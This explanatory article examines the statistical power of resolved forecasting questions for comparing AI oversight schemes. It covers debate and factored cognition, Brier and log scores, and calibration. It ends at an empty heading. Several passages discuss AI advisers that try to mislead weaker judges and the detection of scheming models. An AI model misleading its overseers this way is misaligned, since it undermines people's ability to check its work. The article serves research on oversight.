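# Statistical power of yes/no forecasting questions for comparing oversight schemes

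## Why test oversight schemes on forecasting questions?

An oversight scheme is a procedure that helps people, or weaker AI systems, reach judgments they could not reliably reach unaided. It is needed when whoever does the work knows more than whoever has to judge it, as when an engineer checks the output of an AI model that is better at the task than she is. AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight. They can test a scheme by using it to assign probabilities to real events, then scoring those probabilities once the outcomes are known. Each event provides only one yes or no, so a better scheme can easily score worse over dozens or even hundreds of questions. These tests often lack statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size between two schemes when that difference exists.

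*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists seven proposed schemes for scalable oversight, which it defines narrowly as weaker AI systems monitoring stronger ones. In debate, the best known, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, on the theory that lying is a bad strategy when the opponent can expose the lie. Most of the schemes break a task that is too hard to judge into subtasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this helps only if people can judge the subtasks more easily than the whole, and leaves open how far that holds for the research tasks that matter most in AI safety. One of its examples is the subtask of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether a newer model is scheming. Experts may still disagree about this, even though it is a small piece of a larger argument.

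### Ought and factored cognition

Factored cognition means splitting a hard question among many people, each of whom sees only a small part of it, and combining their contributions into an answer. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran experiments on it with human participants. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains the motive by contrasting two kinds of task. Anyone can check who won a game of Go or whether a company's revenue rose, and developers know how to train AI systems on tasks like these. Finding a book that will help a particular reader is different, because working out what would count as help is a large part of the job. On such open-ended tasks, the person asking cannot easily check the expert's full reasoning or the outcome, which may take years to appear.

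Ought's standard example was a patient choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. Two experts give her opposite answers, and she cannot tell which is better. She can, however, check an answer to a much smaller question, such as which considerations come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts on the subject. Answers to small questions help her assess answers to middling ones, such as which factors to weigh, and those help her make the decision. Ought called this procedure factored evaluation because the judges divide up the work of assessing answers that experts have already produced.

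An experimenter must know the right answer to a question to tell whether judges who work this way pick it. That excludes most of the questions Ought cared about, so it began with reading comprehension. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge had to decide what the author of a music review thought of the album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts who could read the entire review proposed answers, one honest and the other trying to get a plausible falsehood accepted. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and a different judge chose between their answers to each question by the same procedure. Neither expert could lie about quotations from the text. Ought reported in October 2019 that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably.

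Ought (2020) ran another experiment, on film reviews, that isolated the judges further. An expert read a review, made a claim about it and supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations. A different expert added rebuttals, and each judge then assessed a single step without seeing the other steps. The experts' own opinions served as the answer key, but the right answer was not always clear. Under one way of combining the judgments, the verdict disagreed with the experts on 21 of 49 claims, and Ought traced 8 of those errors partly to claims whose truth was itself in doubt.

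### The appeal of questions about the future

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and, as Ought (2020) explained, went on to build a tool for judgmental forecasting, which relies more on people's reasoning about a situation than on extrapolation from a data series. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) described automating such forecasting as "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking". Forecasting suits this purpose because its questions can be hard in much the same way as open-ended ones, yet have answers that can be checked. Predicting whether a bill will become law by New Year is difficult because the evidence is scattered, people's intentions matter, and there is no formula for combining it all, but the answer is known on a fixed date and is determined outside the experiment.

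Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question until it resolves. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, chose forecasting partly because neither the language models nor the experimenters could know the answers while the study was collecting its data. With a fixed set of test questions, an AI model may have met the answers during training, in which case a good score reflects memory. Questions about events that are still open avoid this problem, as *Foresight Arena* (2026) notes. Open questions also put the adviser in a more realistic position. The honest expert in Ought's reading games could look the answer up in the text, but an adviser on a forecasting question may know far more than the person it advises and still be unsure, as may an AI system advising on a policy or a medical decision.

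### Slow answers and misleading advisers

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports that forecasting questions take weeks or months to resolve, and that questions about what would have happened under other circumstances usually never do, because only one course of events takes place. A common shortcut is to have an AI system forecast past events as if they had not happened yet. This is fast, but *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) warns that a system with access to the modern web may find the answer while searching.

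A second limit is that a good accuracy score does not show that an oversight scheme would hold up when the adviser is trying to mislead. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) illustrate this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* with an imaginary scheme called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI argues. Current models are mostly truthful (Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems), so OpenTrust would beat any scheme that pairs a weak judge with a strong AI on accuracy, although it involves no oversight. Instead of accuracy, they propose comparing how strongly the judge believes the AI when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one. If the judge gives those answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, the measure is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. Under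 OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the measure is zero.

That remedy is awkward to apply to forecasting. A researcher could have the AI argue for yes in one run and for no in another, then label the runs true and false once the event resolves. But an honest adviser wouldn't assert either answer to an open question. It might report a 70% chance, and about three in ten such events won't happen, so labels based on the outcome would count some honest advice as false.

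Schoenegger and colleagues found that forecasting accuracy can improve even when people receive poor advice. They gave each of 991 participants six forecasting questions and one of three AI assistants. They instructed one assistant to follow the habits of unusually accurate forecasters, and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). The control group had an older model that gave no numerical predictions. Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. Without one unusual question that strongly affected the results, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the overconfident one. The researchers did not tell the overconfident assistant to deceive anyone, and the control was weak, so the study did not closely resemble a test of oversight. Still, an oversight scheme could show a similar gain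 while its judges accepted a lot of bad advice.

### One question, two forecasts

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. On a random 500 of them, they compared holistic forecasts (probabilities given directly for the whole question) with decomposed forecasts (probabilities built from separate answers to subquestions).

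For the holistic forecast, OpenAI's GPT-5 researched the question on the web, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the research and gave a probability. For the decomposed forecast, an agent first wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast each one. The agent was instructed to phrase each subquestion so that a forecaster who didn't know the main question could answer it. Gemini 3 Pro then received the subforecasts and the original research and gave its probability for the main question. The subquestions were therefore isolated, as Ought's judges had been, but the model making the final forecast saw everything. The design did not include an adviser with a motive to mislead.

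One question in the set asked whether the UK's Sentencing Bill, introduced on 2 September 2025, would receive Royal Assent (the monarch's formal approval, which turns a bill into an Act) on or before 31 December. The probabilities that follow are made up for illustration. Suppose that in late October the holistic forecaster settles on 0.40. For the decomposed forecast, three subforecasters each take one step:

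- Will the House of Commons pass the bill by 31 December? 0.80.
- If it does, will the House of Lords pass it by then? 0.75.
- If both do, will they agree on a single text in time for Royal Assent that year? 0.50.

The bill has to clear every step, so its chance of success is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.30. The final forecaster could adjust that figure, but this example assumes no adjustment.

The bill stalled at the second step. UK Parliament's record shows a Lords version of the bill on 30 October, but the Lords' amendments did not go back to the Commons until 13 January 2026. Royal Assent came on 22 January, 22 days after the deadline (Prison Reform Trust, *Sentencing Act receives Royal Assent*, 2026). A question resolves when its answer is settled as yes (1) or no (0), and this one resolved as no.

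The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, and lower is better. The outcome here was no, which counts as 0, so the holistic forecast of 0.40 gets (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25, a useful no-skill baseline that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives alongside the definition. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and again lower is better. The holistic forecast gave no a probability of 0.60, so its log score is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51.

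| | Probability of yes | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic forecast | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Decomposed forecast | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Decomposed minus holistic | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.15 |

The Brier and log scores are both proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The two scores differ most at the extremes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to an event that happens gets an infinite log score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used the Brier score in their experiments for that reason. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends computing both, together with calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

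The decomposed forecast did better here on both scores. If the two Houses had finished their business before Christmas, it would have done worse on both with the same reasoning, so a single outcome is weak evidence about either scheme.

### The statistical terms

The −0.07 in the table is a paired score difference, meaning one scheme's score minus the other's on the same question. A paired comparison averages this difference over all the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares AI models this way, using only the questions that both models answered, and gives a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference. If each scheme had its own questions, one might look better merely because its questions were easier.

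The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no difference. For Schoenegger and colleagues, it was that forecasters with a strong assistant were as accurate as the control group. When comparing two oversight schemes, it is that the paired difference would average zero over all the questions a researcher might have asked.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the decomposed forecasts come out ahead by an average of 0.01 on the Brier score over 100 questions. Suppose also that the differences on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.10, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. The standard error measures how far that average would typically land from its true value if researchers repeated the study with fresh questions. When the questions are independent, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, here 0.10/√100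 = 0.01, so the lead is one standard error away from zero. If the null hypothesis were true, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large, for one scheme or the other, in about 32% of such studies. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5%, which takes a lead of about two standard errors.

The opposite mistake is missing a difference that exists, and power is the probability of avoiding it. Researchers usually plan for a power of 80%. If decomposition improves the Brier score by 0.01, the study of 100 questions has a power of about 17%, so roughly five out of six such studies would miss the improvement.

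## What does one resolved event reveal about a forecast?

The decomposed forecast scored better than the holistic one on the Sentencing Bill because it gave a missed deadline a 70% chance, while the holistic forecast gave it 60%. Bosse and colleagues explain why a single result like this is weak evidence by comparing forecasting with classification. When a program labels photographs, each photograph has a definite correct label, so one check shows whether the program was right. The correct answer to a forecasting question is the true probability of the event, given the information available at the time of the forecast. Nobody can observe that probability, only a single outcome drawn from it, like one ticket from a drum that holds an unknown mixture of yes and no tickets.

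### A 70% forecast against a 60% forecast

An outcome favours whichever forecast gave it the higher probability, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures by how much. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 70% and another gives it 60%. If the event happens, the outcome favours the 70% forecast by 0.70 to 0.60, or 7 to 6. If it doesn't, the outcome favours the 60% forecast by 0.40 to 0.30, or 4 to 3. Someone who assumes that one of the two forecasts is right, and starts out thinking each equally likely, would give the 70% forecast a 54% chance of being right after a yes and a 43% chance after a no. The Sentencing Bill is the same case with yes and no swapped, so its outcome favoured the decomposed forecast by 7 to 6.

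Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. I. J. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* explains that factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. Two yeses favour the 70% forecast over the 60% forecast by 49 to 36. Seven yeses and three noes, the split the 70% forecast predicts for ten such questions, favour it by only about 5 to 4.

Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that Turing calculated the expected evidence from a codebreaking procedure in advance, as a measure of its value. A researcher can do the same for a forecasting study. If the 70% forecast is right, yes comes up 70% of the time, and the average evidence for that forecast from each question is

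0.7 × ln(7/6) + 0.3 × ln(3/4) = 0.108 − 0.086 = 0.022 nats,

where a nat is the unit of evidence when the logarithms are natural ones. The yeses are common but weak, and the rarer noes are strong enough to cancel most of what the yeses add. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Dividing by the unrounded 0.0216 gives about 139 independent questions before the expected evidence reaches 20 to 1, and the forecasters must disagree by the same ten points on every one of them.

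Even with 139 questions, a study yields evidence of 20 to 1 only on average. Turing found that when the total evidence follows a bell curve, its variance is twice its mean, which Good called "disconcertingly large". The 70/60 example roughly follows this rule. In about half of such studies, the evidence would fall short of 20 to 1, and in about one in ten it would favour the incorrect 60% forecast.

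One outcome can reveal much more when the forecasts are far apart. If one forecaster gives an event 99%, another gives it 60%, and it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the 60% forecast by 40 to 1. But two oversight schemes that use the same research and the same final model, like the two in Bosse and colleagues' experiment, will probably not disagree that sharply often.

### How much of a score is luck

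The statistician David Aldous gives a simple formula that separates chance from error in a squared-error score. In the derivation by Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, p is the true probability and q is the forecast. With probability p the event happens and the forecaster's score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't happen and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

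p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q².

Adding and subtracting p² turns the right-hand side into

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster. The term (q − p)² comes from the forecaster's own error. If the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is ten points off, chance adds 0.25 to the expected score and the error adds 0.01. Because the formula squares the error, an error of five points adds only 0.0025. Since p is unknown, nobody can split the holistic forecast's score of 0.16 on the Sentencing Bill into bad luck and bad judgement.

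The chance term also depends on how uncertain the events are. The Metaculus Journal's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* describes an oracle that claims a Brier score of 0.085. A forecaster who always knew the true probability would get that score on average if the probabilities were all about 9% or 91%, but would get 0.25 on coin flips. A score therefore reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's skill.

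Aldous shows that luck can outweigh a ten-point error. In his example, 100 questions each have a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 every time and scores 25 in total (lower is better), whatever happens. Another forecaster says 0.4 or 0.6 at random on each question, so her expected total is 26. Aldous gives the standard deviation of her total as 0.98 (the exact figure is 1.0) and her chance of beating the perfect forecaster as around 15%.

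She scores 0.16 on each question where she happened to lean towards the actual outcome and 0.36 on each of the others. She ties with the perfect forecaster if she leans the right way on 55 questions and wins if she does so on 56 or more. She has about a 14% chance of winning and another 5% chance of tying. If she says 0.3 or 0.7 instead, her expected total rises to 29, and she needs to lean the right way on at least 61 questions to win, which happens less than 2% of the time.

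Aldous compares scoring forecasts against outcomes to an archery contest in which archers shoot at red targets while the scorer measures the distance to invisible blue ones, each displaced at random from its red target. Archers who hit the red targets all get about the same score. Some less accurate archers miss in the direction of the blue targets often enough to beat them.

A worse forecaster can look more accurate even when her errors aren't random. A reader's comment on the Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* gives the example of a forecaster who always says 55% about events with a true probability of 45%. If more than half the events happen, she looks more accurate than someone who always says 45%. The chance of that is 24% with 51 questions and 8% with 201.

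### Good processes and bad outcomes

In the made-up example, a subforecaster gave a 75% chance that the House of Lords would pass the Sentencing Bill in time, but the bill stalled there. If 75% was the true probability, one such bill in four would stall at that step, and nothing in the reasoning would need correcting, even though the forecast may look careless in hindsight.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, measured how much an outcome sways people's judgment of the decision behind it. They asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy for the rest. The students gave his decision an average of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the odds were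 the same in both versions.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Those who read about a success rated the decision about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher. The gap was still 0.64 among participants who said outcomes shouldn't count.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be relevant. Someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown composition learns a little about how many red cards it contains, while someone who draws from an ordinary deck, putting each card back, learns nothing because they already know the proportion. An oversight scheme is like the unknown deck, so outcomes are evidence about it, but it takes many of them to learn much. Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a particular chain of reasoning was sound, so a researcher who also wants to rate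 the arguments or subquestions that a scheme produced should do so before the questions resolve.

### Calibration and discrimination

A set of resolved questions can reveal a forecaster's calibration and discrimination, which a single question can't. Calibration is the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that a forecaster who gives every event the average frequency is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

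The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score splits exactly into these two qualities and a third term for the uncertainty of the events:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate the terms, a researcher groups the questions by forecast. Let f be the forecast in a group, o the share of its events that happened, and b the base rate, here the share of all events in the set that happened. Miscalibration is the average of (f − o)² over all the questions, discrimination is the average of (o − b)² over the same questions, and uncertainty is b(1 − b). Murphy called discrimination "resolution", a word forecasters also use for the settling of a question.

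Suppose that 40 of 100 events happen. Half of the questions belong to a group in which 10 of 50 events happen, and the other half to a group in which 30 of 50 do. Three forecasters answer all 100:

| Forecasts for the two groups | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 20% and 60% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10% and 80% | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.225 |

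A forecaster who says 10% and 80% sorts the events as well as one who says 20% and 60%, but exaggerates. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation that makes miscalibration and discrimination easier to interpret. Replacing each forecast with the frequency observed in its group changes 10% to 20% and 80% to 60%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20. This improvement of 0.025 is the miscalibration. The corrected forecasts also beat a constant forecast of 40% by 0.04, which is the discrimination. A forecaster therefore does better than the constant forecast only if discrimination exceeds miscalibration.

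The discrimination term doesn't measure whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't has the highest possible discrimination and a miscalibration of 1. Someone who knew the forecasts were always wrong could reverse them to get perfect ones.

With a single question, the decomposition counts the entire score as miscalibration. The observed frequency equals the base rate, and both are either 0 or 1, so uncertainty and discrimination are zero. For the Sentencing Bill, the holistic forecast's miscalibration would be 0.16, even if 40% was exactly the right probability.

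Small question sets also distort the terms of the Brier score decomposition. Researchers usually sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and each bin may hold only a few questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 100 questions, ten each at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the observed frequencies will differ from the forecasts by chance. The expected miscalibration is then about 0.017, although the true value is zero. With 500 questions it falls to about 0.003. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, also warn that the decomposition suits repeated questions of one kind, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. In a mixed set, the choice of which answer counts as yes is partly arbitrary. Asking whether some of the bills will fail, instead of whether they will pass, changes the base rate and can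 shift the split between the terms without changing the Brier score.

With those cautions, the decomposition can show where a scheme's advantage comes from. Bosse and colleagues applied it with ten bins to their full set of questions. They found that GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but GPT-5 had the better Brier score because it discriminated better (0.076 against 0.067).

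On the 500 questions where Bosse and colleagues compared holistic with decomposed forecasts, adding subquestions cut miscalibration from 0.026 to 0.008, but discrimination fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The subquestions seem to have helped by correcting exaggerated or biased probabilities rather than by helping the model tell which events would happen. If so, a statistical correction fitted to earlier holistic forecasts might have done as well with much less work. However, the paper gave no confidence intervals for these figures, and the 0.008 fall in discrimination could be due to chance.

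## How do the Brier and log scores compare two schemes?

On a single question, the Brier and log scores are about equally good at separating an accurate forecast from a slightly worse one. But they weight questions differently, so over a set of questions they can rank the same two oversight schemes in opposite orders.

### Why both scores are proper

If p is the true probability and q the forecast, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as Aldous's derivation showed. The forecaster controls only q, and the expression is smallest when q = p. The expected log score is

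−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope as q changes is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when the forecast is below the true probability and positive when it is above, so this expression is also smallest at q = p. Forecasters don't know p, but the same argument works with their own belief in its place. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of this property to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

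Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) gives the example of the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance and reports f expects a difference of 0.3 + 0.4f, so she does best by reporting 0 instead of 0.3.

Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with a more elaborate score that has the same fault. It treats the forecasters as gamblers who share a pot, and it rewards each one for giving the outcome a higher probability than the group's average. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proves that this score is proper with two forecasters but not with three or more. If the other forecasts are too high on average, a forecaster can gain by reporting less than the true probability.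 A researcher who scored three oversight schemes this way could end up choosing one because its errors were in the opposite direction to the others'.

### The noise in a paired difference

On a yes/no question, a paired score difference can take only two values: D₁ if the event happens and D₀ if it doesn't. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is therefore p(1 − p)(D₁ − D₀)² for any score, as Serafini and colleagues show. For forecasts a and b under the Brier score,

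D₁ = (1 − a)² − (1 − b)² and D₀ = a² − b².

Subtracting gives D₁ − D₀ = −2(a − b), so the variance is

4(a − b)²p(1 − p).

For the log score, D₁ = ln b − ln a and D₀ = ln(1 − b) − ln(1 − a). Subtracting these gives a gap between two log odds. The log odds, or logit, of a probability q is logit q = ln(q/(1 − q)), and the variance is

p(1 − p)(logit a − logit b)².

Pairing removes the chance term p(1 − p) from the average difference, but luck still affects the result through these variances. If the two schemes give the same forecast, the difference is always zero, so the question provides no evidence about which is better. *Foresight Arena*, which proves the Brier formula for an AI forecaster compared with a market price, notes that larger disagreements increase both the evidence and the noise.

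Now suppose that scheme B gives exactly the true probability and scheme A is off by a small amount e. Under the Brier score, A's average disadvantage is e² and the standard deviation is 2e√(p(1 − p)). Under the log score, the corresponding figures are approximately e²/(2p(1 − p)) and e/√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the same result for both scores:

e / (2√(p(1 − p))).

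In the Sentencing Bill example, the match is close even though e is ten points. Suppose the decomposed forecast of 0.30 was exactly right, so the holistic forecast of 0.40 was too high. The differences below are decomposed minus holistic, so a negative figure means the decomposed forecast scored better.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference if the bill misses the deadline | −0.07 | −0.154 |
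| Difference if it meets the deadline | +0.13 | +0.288 |
| Average difference | −0.010 | −0.022 |
| Standard deviation | 0.092 | 0.202 |
| Size of average ÷ standard deviation | 0.109 | 0.107 |

The average gap between two schemes is about twice as large on the log score as on the Brier score, but so is the noise. A larger gap on one score therefore does not indicate stronger evidence.

### Questions near 0 and 1

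By the same formula, an error of a given size is easier to detect when the event is very likely or very unlikely. An error of one percentage point is 0.010 standard deviations when the true probability is 50%, and 0.023 when it is 5%. A researcher combining results from many questions should therefore give more weight to those with probabilities near 0% or 100%.

The best weight for each question is proportional to the average difference between the two schemes' scores divided by the variance of that difference. For the Brier score, this ratio is 1/(4p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability. It is 1 at 50%, about 5 at 5% and about 25 at 1%, so an equally weighted average gives too little weight to questions with probabilities near 0 or 1. For the log score, the ratio is ½ whatever the true probability is, so equal weighting is already close to the best.

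A more general reason for this is that the sum of the log score differences is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, between the two schemes. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that, for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than a likelihood-ratio test. Here the hypotheses are that A's probabilities are right and that B's are right.

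Suppose one scheme always gives the true probability, the other is always off by one percentage point, and half of the questions have a true probability of 50% and half 5%. A study using unweighted Brier scores would need 1.8 to 2 times as many questions as one using log scores. If every true probability lay between 30% and 70%, the two scores would perform almost identically. The advantage of log scores also depends on one scheme being right, or nearly so, and in a real comparison both may be some way off.

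### An unlikely event that happens

Suppose one scheme gives an event a 1% chance, the other gives it 5%, and it happens. The log scores differ by ln 5, or 1.61, and the Brier scores by 0.99² − 0.95², or 0.078. If the forecasts had been 48% and 52%, also four points apart, the gaps would have been 0.080 and 0.040. The gap for the unlikely event is therefore about 20 times as large as the gap near 50% under the log score, but only about twice as large under the Brier score.

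If the event doesn't happen, the 1% forecast does slightly better, by 0.041 on the log score and 0.0024 on the Brier score. Over many such questions, the two forecasts score equally well on the Brier score if 3% of the events happen, and on the log score if about 2.5% do. If the true rate is 2.75%, the 1% forecast scores better on the Brier score and the 5% forecast scores better on the log score, and adding more questions doesn't resolve the disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can disagree in this way whenever both forecasters are imperfect. A proper score guarantees only that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities.

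Serafini and colleagues examined a more extreme case, a map of 10,000 cells, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake. One forecast gave the correct chance and the other gave a third of it. They counted a forecast as the winner only if a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. The correct forecast won 30% of the time with the log score and 21% with the Brier score. Nearly all the other cases had no winner.

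Every cell in that example has the same true probability, so the weights don't affect the comparison. The scores differ because they break even at different points, about 6.1 earthquakes for the log score and 6.7 for the Brier score. As a result, the log score needs at least 12 earthquakes to favour the correct forecast, and the Brier score needs 13. When the lower forecast was correct, it won 15% of the time with either score. With 20,000 cells, the log score was slightly less likely than the Brier score to detect that the lower forecast was correct.

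Only about ten of the ten thousand cells would have an earthquake, so they would provide little data. A study of oversight schemes that used very unlikely events would have the same problem, and changing the scoring rule would help only a little.

### One confident miss

In the 70/60 example, the better forecast gains an average of 0.022 per question on the log score and 0.010 on the Brier score. A single surprise after forecasts of 1% and 5% therefore cancels the gain from about 75 such questions on the log score, and about 8 on the Brier score. That may be fair if the 1% was a considered judgment, but the whole comparison could also be decided by an AI model misreading one question or someone recording one wrong outcome.

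In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared the Brier and log score rankings of ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One forecaster came third on the Brier score and last on the log score because some of that person's extreme forecasts were wrong. Earlier studies had mostly found that the popular proper scores give similar rankings. Ten people and 21 questions are a small sample, but many tests of oversight schemes are not much larger.

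Merkle and Steyvers also report two opposing views of this sensitivity. In one, the log score represents the results of a gambler who bets in proportion to her beliefs and wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. If she assigns zero probability to something that happens, she loses everything, which is why the score is infinite. The other view is that one mistake should not make a forecaster's average score infinite forever.

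Researchers avoid infinite log scores by limiting how extreme a forecast can be. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 were not uncommon in its data and would have to be altered before a log score could be used. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, raised forecasts below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowered those above 99.9% to 99.9%, which caps the log score at about 6.9. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, limited the forecasts his AI agent submitted to between 2% and 98%, so its worst possible log score was 3.9. The choice of limit can change which scheme wins, so researchers should set it before any questions resolve and apply it to both schemes.

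### Jewson's objection to the Brier score

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. In his example, an event happens one time in ten, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 25%. The 0% forecaster has a better expected Brier score by 1/80. Jewson calls the 0% forecast "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens fairly often, while 25% is merely too high. On the log score, the 0% forecaster gets an infinitely bad score the first time the event happens.

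Under the Brier score, the forecast closer to the true probability gets the better expected score, whether it is too high or too low (*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, 2011). Here the true probability is 10%, so a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than one of 25% because it is ten points away rather than fifteen. Whether distance in percentage points is the right measure of closeness depends on how people will use the forecasts.

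Merkle and Steyvers describe a result that makes this more precise. Suppose many people each take a precaution only if the forecast exceeds their own threshold, which is low if the precaution is a small burden compared with the harm it prevents. Every proper score for yes/no events adds up these people's losses, and the scores differ only in how much each threshold counts. The Brier score counts all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

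In Jewson's example, a forecast of 0% misleads people with thresholds below 10%, who should take the precaution and don't. A forecast of 25% misleads people with thresholds between 10% and 25%, who take it needlessly. If thresholds are spread evenly, the 25% forecast does more harm. Jewson's intuition is right for people with very low thresholds, and a scheme for flagging small chances of serious harm would serve such people.

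The log score also gives odd results: under it, a forecast of 90% for the same one-in-ten event would beat 0%, although 90% is wildly wrong. The two scores rank the forecasts in Jewson's example differently only because the low forecast is so extreme. If it were 3% instead of 0%, it would beat 25% on both scores. His example is a good reason to look closely at forecasts near 0 and 1, but a weak reason to give up the Brier score on questions with less lopsided odds.

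The choice of score also matters if developers tune a scheme before testing it. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of the same language model with different proper scores as the reward and tested them on 965 new questions. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the one trained on the log score), and the copy trained on the log score had the best log score (0.513 against 0.519). Gaps that small could be due to chance. Still, the comparison would slightly favour a scheme tuned on the score used in the test over one that was not.

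### Adjustments that cancel and adjustments that don't

In Murphy's data, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. When forecasters have answered different questions, a common remedy is to subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score and add back the average difficulty. For questions from prediction markets, the estimate is the Brier score that the market price would have received.

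This adjustment cannot affect a paired comparison. If g is a question's difficulty and m is the average difficulty, then

(score A − g + m) − (score B − g + m) = score A − score B.

The noise in the paired difference also stays the same. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a company that builds forecasting systems, checked the point on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, a public benchmark of AI forecasting. Within each round, every AI model had answered the same questions, and ranking the models by how far they beat the market gave exactly the same order as ranking them by Brier score. The orders did differ among 23 human forecasters who had answered different questions. (Using a crowd's forecast in place of the outcome is another matter, and can change a paired comparison.)

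Dividing scores by something that varies between questions changes the questions' weights. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* subtracts the average score on each question and then divides by the standard deviation of the forecasters' scores. Suppose scheme A is better than B by 0.02 on a question where that standard deviation is 0.20, and worse by 0.01 on one where it is 0.04. In total, A is ahead by 0.01 before the division but behind by 0.15 afterwards.

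That division can also make a score improper, because the spread of the forecasters' scores depends on the outcome. With only two forecasters, whichever does better on a question always scores one standard deviation better than average, however large or small the original gap was. If one says 1% and the other says 5% about events that happen 5% of the time, the 1% forecaster wins on 95% of the questions and finishes well ahead. The bias should be milder with many forecasters, but a paired comparison of two schemes doesn't need the division.

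### The Brier Index

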